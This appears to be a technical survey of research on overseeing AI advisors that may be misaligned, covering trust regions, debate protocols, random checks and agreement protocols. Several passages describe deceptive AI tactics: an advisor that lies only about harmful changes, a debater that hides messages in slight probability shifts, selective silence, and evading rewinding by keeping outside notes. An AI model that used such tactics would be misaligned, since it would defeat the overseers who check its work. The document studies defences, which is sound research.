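With $N$ equally likely states, following the advice still gives the overseer at least an $\alpha$ chance of being right, but ignoring it now gives her only a $1/N$ chance. With ten states and $\alpha=0.2$, she is right at least twice as often if she follows an advisor that is probably misaligned. Even if the advisor always lies when misaligned, the state it names is right 20 per cent of the time. The other nine states share the remaining 80 per cent, so each is right only about 9 per cent of the time on average.

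If there are again two states, but one has a prior probability of 0.9, an overseer who ignores the advice chooses that state and is right nine times out of ten. Following the advice still guarantees her a probability $\alpha$ of being right, so the advisor is useful to her only if $\alpha$ is above 0.9.

### The general thresholds

Dworczak and Smolin prove two results about thresholds. One applies when the overseer has only two actions and no private evidence. Let $G$ be the expected gain from the second action over the first, counting only the cases in which the advisor's true belief favours the second. Let $L$ be the expected loss from it in the cases where that belief favours the first. The overseer should trust every report if

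$$\alpha>\frac{\max\{L,G\}}{L+G}$$

and no report if $\alpha$ is below this value. The theorem requires $L$ and $G$ to be positive and unequal, and the advisor's belief must never leave the two actions exactly tied.

For the prior of 0.9, $L=0.9$ and $G=0.1$, so the threshold is 0.9. With two equally likely states, $L$ and $G$ are equal, a case the theorem excludes, but the formula still gives the 0.5 found by hand.

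In the approvals example, 98 per cent of changes are good, and approving one gains 1 unit over blocking it, so $G=0.98$. The other 2 per cent are harmful, and approving one loses 100 units, so $L=2$. The threshold is $2/2.98$, or about 0.67. It rises only to 0.69 if the aligned advisor gets 5 per cent of its verdicts wrong at random.

The other result concerns whether the advisor can help anyone. Dworczak and Smolin define minimal viable alignment as the highest $\alpha$ at which a misaligned advisor can fully cancel out the honest reports, so that no message moves the overseer's belief from her prior. Above that level, the advisor helps in at least some decisions, and in every decision where even the slightest evidence about the state has value. If the advisor has finitely many possible beliefs, minimal viable alignment always lies between $1/N$ and $1/2$. If it has $K$ possible beliefs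 and none is a linear combination of the others, minimal viable alignment is exactly $1/K$.

An advisor that always knows the state has $N$ possible beliefs, each assigning probability 1 to a different state, so its minimal viable alignment is $1/N$. This matches the hand calculations for equally likely states. The threshold of 0.9 is consistent with this value. The second result, that an alignment probability above one half is enough, applies only to decisions in which every piece of evidence has value, and a choice between two actions is not one of them. Suppose $\alpha=0.7$ and a misaligned advisor always lies. When the advisor names the unlikely state, the probability of that state rises from 10 to about 21 per cent. This changes the overseer's belief but not the best action, because the other state is still more likely.

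Suppose the overseer has a third option, which is to get a second opinion worth 0.85 whatever the state. She can then choose the likely state when the advisor names it and get the second opinion when it doesn't. This guarantees her $0.7\times0.985+0.3\times0.765$, or about 0.92, compared with 0.9 if she ignores the advisor. The third option also lowers the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.61. An overseer therefore needs a more trustworthy advisor if she can only approve or block than if she can also take an intermediate step, such as getting a second opinion.

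More states don't always lower the threshold. Dworczak and Smolin give an example in which the advisor's beliefs and the payoffs are both spread symmetrically around a centre. A liar can then report the opposite of any belief, and the threshold is one half however many states there are. With only two actions, the threshold is never below one half.

In all of these cases the overseer can ignore the advisor, so having one never lowers her guarantee. This may not hold when an opponent can respond to the advisor's presence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a defender who must guess a state and an AI that can privately tell her what it is. The AI always has an incentive to tell her, because guessing correctly always raises her payoff. An attacker who foresees this changes its move, and the defender ends up worse off than without the AI. She would avoid this loss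 if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing useful, but it can't do so credibly, because it will still have an incentive to tell her once it knows the state.

### The trust region

When the overseer has only two actions, she either believes the advisor's report completely or ignores it. Dworczak and Smolin's main theorem is that when her response can vary by degrees, every optimal rule is equivalent to one with a trust region, which is a connected set of beliefs. If the reported belief lies inside the region, she accepts it, combines it with her own evidence by Bayes' rule and acts on the result. If it lies outside, she first replaces it with the closest belief on the region's boundary, then does the same.

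What counts as closest depends on the decision. Let $U(\mu)$ be the overseer's expected payoff when the advisor's belief is $\mu$ and she acts on it, and let $h(\mu\mid m)$ be her expected payoff when the belief is $\mu$ but she acts as if it were $m$. The Bregman distance is the difference,

$$D(\mu,m)=U(\mu)-h(\mu\mid m),$$

which is what she expects to lose by acting on the wrong belief. Two beliefs that lead to nearly the same action are close together, even if the probabilities look far apart. When the overseer moves an extreme report to the boundary, she picks the point that would cost her least if the report were true. A misaligned advisor picks the report in the region that costs her most, given what it knows.

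In Dworczak and Smolin's medical example, a doctor decides whether to order further tests, and an AI system reads the patient's scan. The patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and the doctor gets a payoff of 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. Before anyone examines the patient, the probability of sickness that the doctor will arrive at is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and so is the AI's. In this case the Bregman distance between two beliefs is the square of the difference between them.

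By symmetry the trust region runs from some value $t$ to $1-t$. The doctor treats every report below $t$ as if it were $t$. Such reports can come from an aligned AI whose belief really is below $t$, or from a misaligned one that thinks the patient is probably sick and wants to prevent the tests. Reading them all as $t$ is correct only if the true beliefs behind them average $t$:

$$\frac{\alpha\,\tfrac{t^2}{2}+(1-\alpha)\,\tfrac38}{\alpha t+(1-\alpha)\,\tfrac12}=t,
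\qquad\text{so}\qquad
t=\frac{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)(1+2\alpha)}-(1-\alpha)}{2\alpha}$$

for $\alpha$ above one half. At one half or below, the region contains only the prior, and the doctor ignores the AI. The table shows how often she decides correctly when she uses the best region for each value of $\alpha$. The last column is her guarantee if she takes every report at face value.

| $\alpha$ | Trust region | Correct if aligned | Correct in the worst case | Guarantee | Guarantee at face value |
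|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% only | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 45–55% | 77.3% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.75 | 36–64% | 80.2% | 66.1% | 76.7% | 68.8% |
| 0.9 | 24–76% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 0.95 | 17–83% | 83.0% | 48.1% | 81.2% | 80.4% |
| 1 | 0–100% | 83.3% | 25.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9, the AI reports a 99 per cent chance of sickness and the doctor's own evidence suggests 10 per cent. Taken at face value, the report combines with her evidence to give about 92 per cent. The trust region cuts the report back to 76 per cent, which lowers the combined figure to 26 per cent, and she doesn't order the tests. If she took every report at face value, the AI would be worth consulting only for $\alpha$ above about 0.86. With the trust region, it is worth consulting whenever $\alpha$ exceeds one half, although the gain at 0.6 is tiny.

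Extreme reports stay outside the region for every $\alpha$ below 1, because an aligned AI rarely holds such beliefs and a misaligned one would report them often if the doctor believed them. If missing a sick patient is worse than ordering needless tests, the region moves up, so the doctor accepts higher reports of sickness than before but is more sceptical of reassuring ones.

When there are many states, the region can have a complicated shape. It isn't always convex, so it can leave out beliefs that lie between two beliefs it contains. Dworczak and Smolin don't expect a manageable general formula for it.

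### Why the rule needs no commitment

Dworczak and Smolin show that an overseer who chooses a rule in advance for its worst case has no reason to abandon it once a particular report arrives, so she doesn't need a binding promise to follow it. They treat the problem as a game between the overseer and a misaligned advisor that wants to minimize her payoff. If there are finitely many possible beliefs and types of private evidence, the game has a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, and the overseer's strategy in that pair is an optimal rule.

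For at least one way of lying, Bayes' rule recommends the same action as the trust region after every report. In the medical example, the misaligned AI spreads its false reports over all the values below $t$, in such proportions that the true beliefs behind each of those values average exactly $t$. A doctor who expects this and hears "5 per cent" would conclude that the chance is $t$, so she would gain nothing by departing from the rule. Even with infinitely many possible reports, one can check that a proposed rule is optimal by finding a way of lying that makes the rule the best response to every report.

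### When the advisor's bias is known

Economists usually study a milder conflict, in which the advisor has a definite preference and the overseer knows what it is. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed advice of this kind, which economists call cheap talk because messages cost nothing and nobody can verify them. They found that the expert in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them. The theorem stands.)

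Suppose an AI agent knows what share of a computing budget its task needs, and every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The overseer wants to grant exactly that share, while the agent wants 10 points more. Each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between the share granted and the share they want. The overseer can't trust an exact report, because the agent would add 10 points if she believed it and 20 if she subtracted 10.

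But the agent can credibly tell her whether the share is below or above 30 per cent. She then grants 15 or 65 per cent, the middle of the reported range. When the true share is exactly 30, the agent would like 40, which is halfway between the two grants, so it is indifferent. It prefers the smaller grant when the share is below 30 and the larger one when it is above, so it tells the truth in both cases. No report with three ranges is credible, so with a bias of 10 points the advice conveys only one bit, however much the agent knows and however long its message. With a bias of 1 point, up to seven ranges are possible, and with a bias of 25 points or more the agent can't credibly convey anything.

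Cheap talk loses detail over the whole scale, whereas a trust region lets the doctor use moderate reports unchanged and loses detail only at the extremes. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the overseer can work out which ranges are credible because she knows the size and direction of the advisor's bias. She cannot do this with an AI system whose aims nobody can identify.

Adding random errors to the channel can make biased advice more informative. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) proves that in the setting of the budget example, a small amount of noise can raise welfare for almost every size of bias. The paper recalls an example by the economist Roger Myerson. The sender releases a carrier pigeon in only one of two states, and the pigeon arrives only half the time. If no pigeon comes, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. That doubt makes communication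 possible where reliable messages would have failed. The result again depends on knowing the sender's preferences, and it offers no protection against a sender who only wants to do harm.

### Choosing what the AI gets to see

The overseer may also be able to limit what the advisor knows. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a hospital that knows from its records what fraction of patients need a treatment. The hospital chooses which further patient attributes to show an AI, which then reports how need for the treatment varies with them. Treatment is worth 1 for a patient who needs it and −1 for one who doesn't, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital rejects any report that conflicts with its records, so even a misaligned AI must produce figures with the right overall average.

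Suppose 40 per cent of patients need the treatment, and the hospital shows the AI an attribute that divides all the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients in need, the AI reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the groups are the same, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do, which still averages to 40 per cent. The hospital then treats the entire larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

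The hospital can limit the damage by showing an attribute that singles out slightly less than 20 per cent of patients. To get the remaining patients treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them need it, which would push the average above 40 per cent. The AI can therefore influence only the small group's treatment, so the hospital gains or loses at most about 0.2 per patient.

If the hospital puts the chance that the AI is aligned above two thirds, it should show the full attribute. Between one half and two thirds it should show the limited attribute, and below one half it should show nothing. (Fudenberg and Liang state these results in terms of the weight on the worst case, which is one minus the chance of alignment.) When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the limited attribute is never strictly best, so the hospital should show the full attribute if the chance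 of alignment is above one half and nothing if it is below.

A check against known totals also helps in the approvals example. If the advisor must label all 1,000 changes in advance, and the overseer blocks everything unless exactly 20 are labeled "harmful", the worst a misaligned advisor can do is flag 20 good changes and pass all the harmful ones. The worst loss falls from 2,980 to 2,020 units, and the threshold for following the advice falls from 0.67 to about 0.51.

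In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the overseer knows how informative the advisor's evidence is and has no reason to share her own evidence with the advisor. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the hospital doesn't know how patients' attributes relate to need, so it protects against misalignment mainly by limiting how many patients the AI can affect.

### Where the probability comes from

All of these thresholds assume a known $\alpha$, but an overseer may have no good way to find it. If the doctor uses the trust region for $\alpha=0.9$ and the true value is 0.6, her guarantee is only 71.5 per cent, so she would have done better to ignore the AI.

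She needs only a lower bound on $\alpha$. An aligned advisor never leaves her worse off than the worst case, so the guarantee of any fixed rule never falls as $\alpha$ rises. If she is confident that $\alpha$ is at least 0.75, she can use the region from 36 to 64 per cent and be guaranteed 76.7 per cent. If the true value is 0.9, she gets 78.8 per cent, less than a point below what she could have got had she known it. Fudenberg and Liang's approach doesn't require a probability. They derive the list of best-case and worst-case payoffs that no other choice of attributes improves on, and a hospital can choose from that list according to how large a loss it could bear. The third and fourth columns of the doctor's table can serve the same purpose.

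The more serious difficulty is that one number may hide misalignment that varies from task to task. The model assumes that the advisor's alignment doesn't depend on the state, but the deceptive advisor in the approvals example breaks this assumption by lying only about the harmful changes. An overseer who took $\alpha$ to be the share of truthful reports would put it at 0.98, far above the threshold of 0.67, and would wrongly follow the advice. In the model's terms, this advisor is misaligned. The relevant probability is the chance that the overseer is dealing with such an advisor, which a count of truthful answers doesn't reveal.

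Misalignment is easier to handle when it follows categories the overseer can see, because she can set a separate threshold for each. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 changes are to configuration files, including 12 of the 20 harmful ones. The threshold is then $1{,}200/1{,}288$, or about 0.93, for configuration files and about 0.53 for the rest. An overseer who believes that $\alpha$ is 0.9 for both groups would block every change to a configuration file, losing 88 units, and follow the advice on everything else. If the advisor is always wrong on configuration files but reliable elsewhere, she loses only those 88 units. If she had applied the single threshold of 0.67 to all the changes, she would have followed the advice throughout and lost 1,288 units.

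Fudenberg and Liang find a similar pattern among groups of patients. As the chance of misalignment rises, the hospital cuts back what the AI can influence, one group at a time. In their example, it does this for a group in which 65 per cent of patients need treatment once the chance of misalignment passes about 13 per cent. For a group in which 52 per cent need treatment, it does so only when that chance reaches about 48 per cent.

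Separate thresholds work only for categories that the overseer can recognise. If the advisor lies about the changes that are hardest to understand or that the overseer is least likely to inspect, she may have no label that identifies them. She also needs a defensible lower bound on $\alpha$ for each category, and finer categories leave her with less evidence about each one.

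## Counting only what the overseer has to check

An overseer who can check an answer doesn't need to know how likely the advisor is to be honest. Suppose again that a fault entered one of a million successive versions of a program, and an advisor names the version. The overseer can check this with two tests, because the named version must fail and the one before it must pass. If the advisor is wrong, she has wasted at most two tests and can still find the fault herself in about 20.

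Where checks like this exist, the relevant measure is how much the overseer has to read. But many claims have no short check. An overseer can show that a change is harmful with one inspection, but needs 1,000 inspections to confirm that none of 1,000 changes is harmful. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to shorten such checks. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers before a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

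The approvals example shows how much a second advisor can reduce the overseer's loss. Suppose two systems each label all 1,000 changes, and one of them is always right, but the overseer doesn't know which. She inspects any change on which their labels differ, then follows the system that was right. That one inspection brings her loss to zero. But if both systems make the same mistakes on configuration files, their labels never differ on those files, and she still loses 1,200 units.

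### Cross-examination

Debate query complexity applies to questions already written as formal computations. Let $f$ be a function that gives a yes-or-no answer, 1 or 0, for every input $x$ of $n$ bits. Both debaters see $x$. Alice argues that $f(x)=0$ and Bob that $f(x)=1$, and they take turns writing bits. The judge then reads $\ell$ bits from the input or the debate, choosing each one based on what she has read so far, and gives her verdict. The debate is valid if, for every $x$, the debater who is right can force the correct verdict whatever the other writes. The debate query complexity of $f$, written $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$, is the smallest $\ell$ for which a valid debate exists. It counts only the bits the judge reads, so the debate itself can be millions of bits long.

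Cross-examination is the main method for keeping $\ell$ small. It treats the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, including the final one, which gives the answer.
2. Bob points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, he can point to that instead, since it contradicts her own claim.
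3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, the value Alice gave it and the values of its two inputs.
4. She rules for Bob if the gate's value is wrong or if he pointed to a final value of 1. Otherwise she rules for Alice.

If the true answer is 0, an honest Alice writes only correct values, and Bob has no error to point to. If the true answer is 1, Alice must either write 1 at the end or make a mistake somewhere. The earliest gate where her value differs from the true one has correct inputs and a wrong output, so the judge can see the error by looking at that gate alone.

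It takes $\log s$ bits to name one of $s$ gates, and the judge reads three values, so

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le \log s+3.$$

For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, about a million, that comes to 23 bits.

Suppose an AI agent's activity log has $2^{20}$ entries, each 0 or 1, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. A judge working alone must read every entry, because changing any one of them changes the answer. A circuit can compare the entries in pairs, then compare the results in pairs, and so on, which takes $2^{20}-1$ gates. With cross-examination, the judge can answer the question after reading 23 bits.

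For shallow circuits made of AND and OR gates, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a method that can slightly reduce how much the judge has to read. Suppose the final gate is an AND gate, and Alice says that its value is 0. At least one of its inputs must then be 0, and she says which. That input comes from an OR gate, which is 0 only if both its inputs are 0, so Bob names one that he says is 1. They continue until they reach one bit of the original input, which the judge reads. If no path through the circuit passes through more than 20 gates, the judge reads at most 21 bits in total. If a million gates form one long chain, the judge might have to read about a million bits, whereas cross-examination would still require only 23.

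### Why about log n bits are necessary

A judge who reads $\ell$ bits can reach at most $2^\ell-1$ places, counting every path her reading might take. If the answer depends on all $n$ input bits, those places must include every input bit. Otherwise, changing a bit she can never read could change the correct answer without affecting which debater could win. So $\ell$ must be more than $\log n$. For the activity log, this means at least 21 bits, and cross-examination needs at most two more. Choosing places at random helps little, since a judge who accepts a one-in-three chance of error still needs at least $\log n-3$ bits.

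Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns how far this economy extends:

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly}=\{f:\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le O(\log n)\}.$$

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with unlimited time but with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It includes finding the winner under perfect play in generalised versions of many board games, which probably takes exponential time. The suffix "poly" means that the computer also gets a crib sheet, whose length is limited in the same way. The sheet may depend on the input's length but not on its content.

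One half of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own procedure. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had shown that a judge with limited time can settle any PSPACE problem by reading a whole debate. Her procedure is a computation, so Alice can write out every step and Bob can point to a false one. A new judge then checks only the step Bob points to. If the input has 1,000 bits and the procedure uses $1{,}000^3$ gates, the new judge reads 33 bits.

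For the other half, suppose $a\log n$ bits are enough. The judge can then reach fewer than $n^a$ places, so the debaters can skip every round she never reads, and her instructions fit in a table of limited length. This table serves as the crib sheet.

It would be hard to prove that an ordinary problem needs much more than $\log n$ bits. Any proof that some efficiently solvable problem needs $\log n+6$ bits would also show that any circuit solving it needs at least $8n$ gates. The best lower bound proved so far for any specific problem of this kind is only about $5n$ gates.

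### Debaters that cannot find every flaw

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds Alice's false step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list weaker debaters as an open problem. When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can build an argument from many parts, knowing that one is false but that its opponent has no efficient way to find out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

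The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) forbids arguments that depend too heavily on any single part. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice names 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie. If Alice names only 50 papers, one false statement may be enough to reverse the result, and Bob's chance of finding it may be only one in 50. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

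Fractional block sensitivity, $\rho$, measures this fragility. Solving the optimization problem that defines $\rho$ also gives Bob a way to choose among the statements that catches a lie with probability at least $1/\rho$. Here $\rho$ is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Alice may have to defend each chosen statement with a further argument of the same kind. If there are $d$ levels and a human judges only the last statement, Bob's chance of exposing a false claim in one debate is at least $1/\rho^d$.

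With three levels of 99 statements each, a full check would take 970,299 human judgments. If $\rho$ is at most 4 at every level, each debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and about 293 debates, each ending in one judgment, expose it with 99 per cent probability. That is far less than a full check requires, but still far more than 23 bits. It is also close to the best possible, because Li, Xun and colleagues prove that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs a number of judgments proportional to $\rho^d$.

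The black box matters because few questions in oversight are given as circuits. Whether a software change is harmful, or a contract clause fair, depends on somebody's judgment. Theorists represent such a judgment as an oracle, a function they can query but not inspect. Unlike the oracle in advice complexity, this one answers only the question put to it. A disputed step may then require the judge to read an entire clause and decide whether it is fair, so counting that step as one query leaves out most of the judge's work.

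### Doing without an honest opponent

Debate also needs at least one debater to argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this assumption especially worrying in *How to Avoid Debate*, and add that the two debaters must have equal abilities and the right incentives. They ask when an overseer can check a single advisor instead.

They answer that she can do so with few checks when the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the underlying answers are wrong. Suppose an advisor reads 10,000 passages of a company's records and concludes that the company broke no law. If this conclusion would hold with errors in up to 5 per cent of the passages, the advisor must misreport more than 500 of them to make a false conclusion look right. An overseer who checks 59 passages at random then has a less than 5 per cent chance of missing all the false reports.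 She would need the same 59 checks for a million passages.

The approvals have no such tolerance, since one harmful change among the 1,000 is enough to do damage, and 50 random checks can easily miss all of the deceptive advisor's lies. Other researchers had already proved that no efficient method of checking a single advisor works for every computation that relies on outside judgments. If the result depends on every answer, the overseer has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues suggest building in tolerance, for example by rephrasing a question or putting it to several people and taking the majority answer.

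The overseer must also make sure that the advisor doesn't adapt its answers to her checks. Chen and colleagues have the advisor commit to its records at the start through checksums, which are short codes computed from the data. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the overseer usually controlling the computer on which the advisor runs. She saves a copy of the advisor's state, asks one question, and restores the copy before asking the next, so no answer can depend on the other questions.

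The tests used computations with between $2^8$ and $2^{26}$ calls to a judge, a small program that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels. The method needed a median of about 76 calls, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. For computations with more than about seven million calls, it was faster than repeating the whole computation. The guarantee fails if the advisor can keep notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't restore, which is a real possibility for an agent with access to files or the internet.

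### A judge who makes mistakes

In cross-examination, the verdict depends on one step. As with an advisor's errors, repeating the check helps if the judge's mistakes are random but not if they are consistent. If the judge always gets one kind of gate wrong, and a gate of that kind can change the final answer, a dishonest Alice can put her error there, and an honest Bob who points to it will lose.

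Repeated debates have the opposite weakness, since random mistakes add up. In the example, an honest Alice must win all 293 debates. If the human judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true statements, she has about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least once. The overseer could allow her a few losses, but would then need more debates to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras allows human judgments to vary from one occasion to the next. At each step Alice states the probability of a particular outcome, and if Bob objects, the judge estimates that probability from independent samples. Even in a favourable case, where small errors in the steps have little effect on the final answer, the judge has to detect a discrepancy of one part in 600. With the constants in the proof, the judge then needs about 20 million samples to settle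 one disputed human judgment.

Wrong verdicts do further damage when developers use debates for training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from her verdicts. For some problems, the best learner gives $d$ wrong answers if every verdict is correct, but at least on the order of $d\cdot k$ if $k$ verdicts are wrong. With $d=10$, 20 wrong verdicts could lead to 200 wrong answers, up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees correct answers most of the time, it makes at most about $k$ errors plus a term that grows more slowly.

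Lechner and colleagues also describe problems that opposing debaters never learn but on which two cooperating debaters make only a fixed number of mistakes. This is consistent with the results on checking, which assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debate can reach the right verdict by honest means and still mislead the overseer about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody checks that impression because the debate isn't about the cause.

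They analyse this in the protocol in which Alice states probabilities. She moves each one slightly up or down to encode a hidden message. Shifts smaller than $1/(16d)$, where $d$ now stands for the protocol's precision parameter, hardly change her chance of winning. In the favourable case above, $d$ is 150, so this is a shift of 1 in 2,400. Over $T$ steps, however, the information revealed by shifts of size $\Delta$ grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, until she has conveyed the whole message.

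As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to a persistent drift over the last $W$ steps, even when no single statement is far enough from the truth to justify an objection. This lets him detect shifts of $1/(d\sqrt W)$ or more, so a window of 256 steps catches the largest shifts that Alice could previously make safely. An unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and an Alice who shifts her statements by a detectable amount wins less than 1 per cent of the time. The judge has more to check, and smaller shifts still go undetected. An overseer who reads only 23 bits can receive at most 23 bits of unwanted suggestion, so the danger is greater for people who later read the full transcript.

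Sometimes the overseer isn't allowed to see the evidence. For example, an employer may need to know that a worker is fit to work at heights without seeing the worker's medical records. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether an overseer can verify such a conclusion while learning nothing else about the data. They prove that no general method exists when the conclusion depends on outside judgments or experiments, even if the check can take far longer than the original computation.

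The reasoning is easiest to see with a secret drug molecule that is supposed to pass a series of laboratory tests. The overseer can't request a test without submitting the molecule's structure. If she never requests one for the right molecule, an advisor can invent the results. The impossibility extends to debates in which only the honest debater knows the secret. If both know it, the dishonest one can reveal it.

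The result changes if the laboratory or the doctor digitally signs each answer, because the advisor can then prove that it holds genuine signed answers supporting its conclusion without showing them. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, this works for every such computation, and the overseer has little to check. She doesn't need an honest opponent or a robust conclusion, but she must trust whoever signs the answers. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) uses both signed answers and random checks to maintain certificates for a computation that is still growing, which might suit an agent that works for days.

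### Proofs on request and selective silence

Cole Wyeth and Abram Demski, who work on the theory of AI agents, propose a stricter way to use a single advisor. The overseer chooses a mathematical statement and asks for a proof, and a program checks the result. She doesn't read the proof, so it can't persuade or manipulate her. The advisor chooses only whether to supply a valid proof, which is one bit per request. An advisor that could choose which statements to prove would have far more influence.

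In the approvals example, suppose the firm has a precise definition of a harmless change. The overseer approves a change only if the checker has accepted a proof that it is harmless, and blocks the rest. If the advisor proves 600 changes harmless, the overseer's loss falls from 980 to 380 units. A hostile advisor can withhold every proof, but it can't push her loss above 980, because she never takes a lack of objections as a reason to approve a change.

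The advisor can do harm by staying silent when the overseer has to draw a conclusion from several partial answers. Wyeth and Demski illustrate this with a choice between a sure payment of 6 and a gamble on ten numbers, each with a hidden digit. One number is drawn at random, with equal probability, and the gamble pays 10 if its digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The overseer can't work out the digits herself, but she can check any digit the advisor reveals.

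If the advisor reveals seven digits that pay, the gamble is worth at least 7, and she should take it. If it reveals five, the gamble is worth at least 5, but she shouldn't raise that to 7.5 by assuming that each of the other digits has an even chance of paying. An advisor that knows all ten may have revealed the five that pay and withheld the five that don't. In that case, taking the gamble would mean giving up 6 for something worth 5, even though every digit the advisor revealed was correct.

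Fewer revelations can do more damage. The table assumes that the advisor reveals every digit that pays and no others.

| Digits that pay, all revealed | Value if she gives the rest even odds | True value | Gain over the sure 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3 | −3 |

Wyeth and Demski's remedy is to assume the worst about anything the advisor might have been able to reveal, which they call cryptographic pessimism. The overseer then counts every hidden digit as worthless and gambles only if she knows that at least seven pay. She never does worse than the sure 6, but she may turn down a good gamble when the advisor was silent only because it didn't know. Suppose she has seen five digits that pay. She gives probability $q$ to the advisor being silent only because it doesn't know the rest, and assumes that otherwise the rest pay nothing. The gamble is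 then worth $5+2.5q$, so she should take it if $q$ is above 0.4. But this requires her to estimate $q$, and checking was supposed to make that kind of estimate unnecessary.

She can avoid the estimate if she knows that the advisor can't recover some of the digits. In a second version of the example, five digits are moderately hard to recover, and the other five are too hard even for the advisor, under standard cryptographic assumptions. If the advisor reveals the first five and they all pay, she learns nothing from its silence about the rest, so even odds are reasonable for those and the gamble really is worth 7.5.

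Wyeth and Demski intended this as one step in a longer plan. The overseer and a slightly more capable advisor would work together under such rules, developers would train a new system to imitate the pair, and that system would oversee the next advisor. Critics objected that "harm" is too complicated to appear in a proof about the real world. Wyeth replied that he was looking for rules that prevent harm in expectation, judged by the overseer's values, and that not all of them needed complete proofs. He put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 25 per cent even if everyone carried out the plan correctly.

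He has since come to doubt that the plan would work, for reasons he connects with his post *Paradigms for computation*, partly because a large language model's training may already have involved a huge amount of calculation, which makes it very hard to limit what the model can compute. An overseer who can't limit the advisor's abilities can't tell which of its silences are innocent, and in the gamble she must again wait for seven digits that pay. He still thinks the proposal is useful as a simplified problem for theorists.

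## Counting the messages needed to reach agreement

An overseer often knows things that her advisor doesn't. A doctor can feel how a patient reacts to touch, which is hard to record as data, while a model was trained on data from more patients than she will ever see. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth start from this case and look for a better option than having the doctor either obey the model or ignore it. When each side holds part of the evidence, it is natural to measure how long a conversation they need to combine it.

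### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who reason by Bayes' rule from the same prior beliefs cannot "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal, even if neither knows the other's evidence. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if there are finitely many possible states, two such people can reach this agreement in finitely many steps by taking turns announcing their estimates.

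This example adapts a standard one from economics to oversight. A program has a fault in one of nine modules, each equally likely, and modules 3 and 4 handle payments. The overseer and the advisor want to estimate the probability that the fault affects payments. The advisor's analysis shows whether the fault is in modules 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The overseer's tests show whether it is in modules 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows how the other's method groups the modules, but not the result. The fault is in module 1.

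1. The advisor has narrowed the fault to modules 1–3, so it announces 33 per cent.
2. The overseer has narrowed it to modules 1–4, so she announces 50 per cent.
3. The advisor announces 33 per cent again. If the fault were in module 4, the advisor could now work that out and would announce 100 per cent.
4. The overseer therefore rules out module 4 and lowers her estimate to 33 per cent.

She changes her mind because the advisor did not change its estimate. Neither of them has described any evidence, yet they both reach the figure they would have reached by sharing all of it.

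### How many messages are enough

Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asks how long such a conversation can last. He requires the two estimates to be within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$, and proves that

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages are always enough. To agree within 10 percentage points with 90 per cent probability, the two sides need at most 1,000 messages. To agree within 25 points with 75 per cent probability, they need at most 64.

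The proof follows the average of the squared estimate over all possible states. Let $a$ be the estimate one side has just announced and $b$ the other side's estimate after hearing it. Because the listener takes the announcement into account, her new estimate equals $a$ on average, and it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[b^2]-\mathbb{E}[a^2]=\mathbb{E}[(b-a)^2].$$

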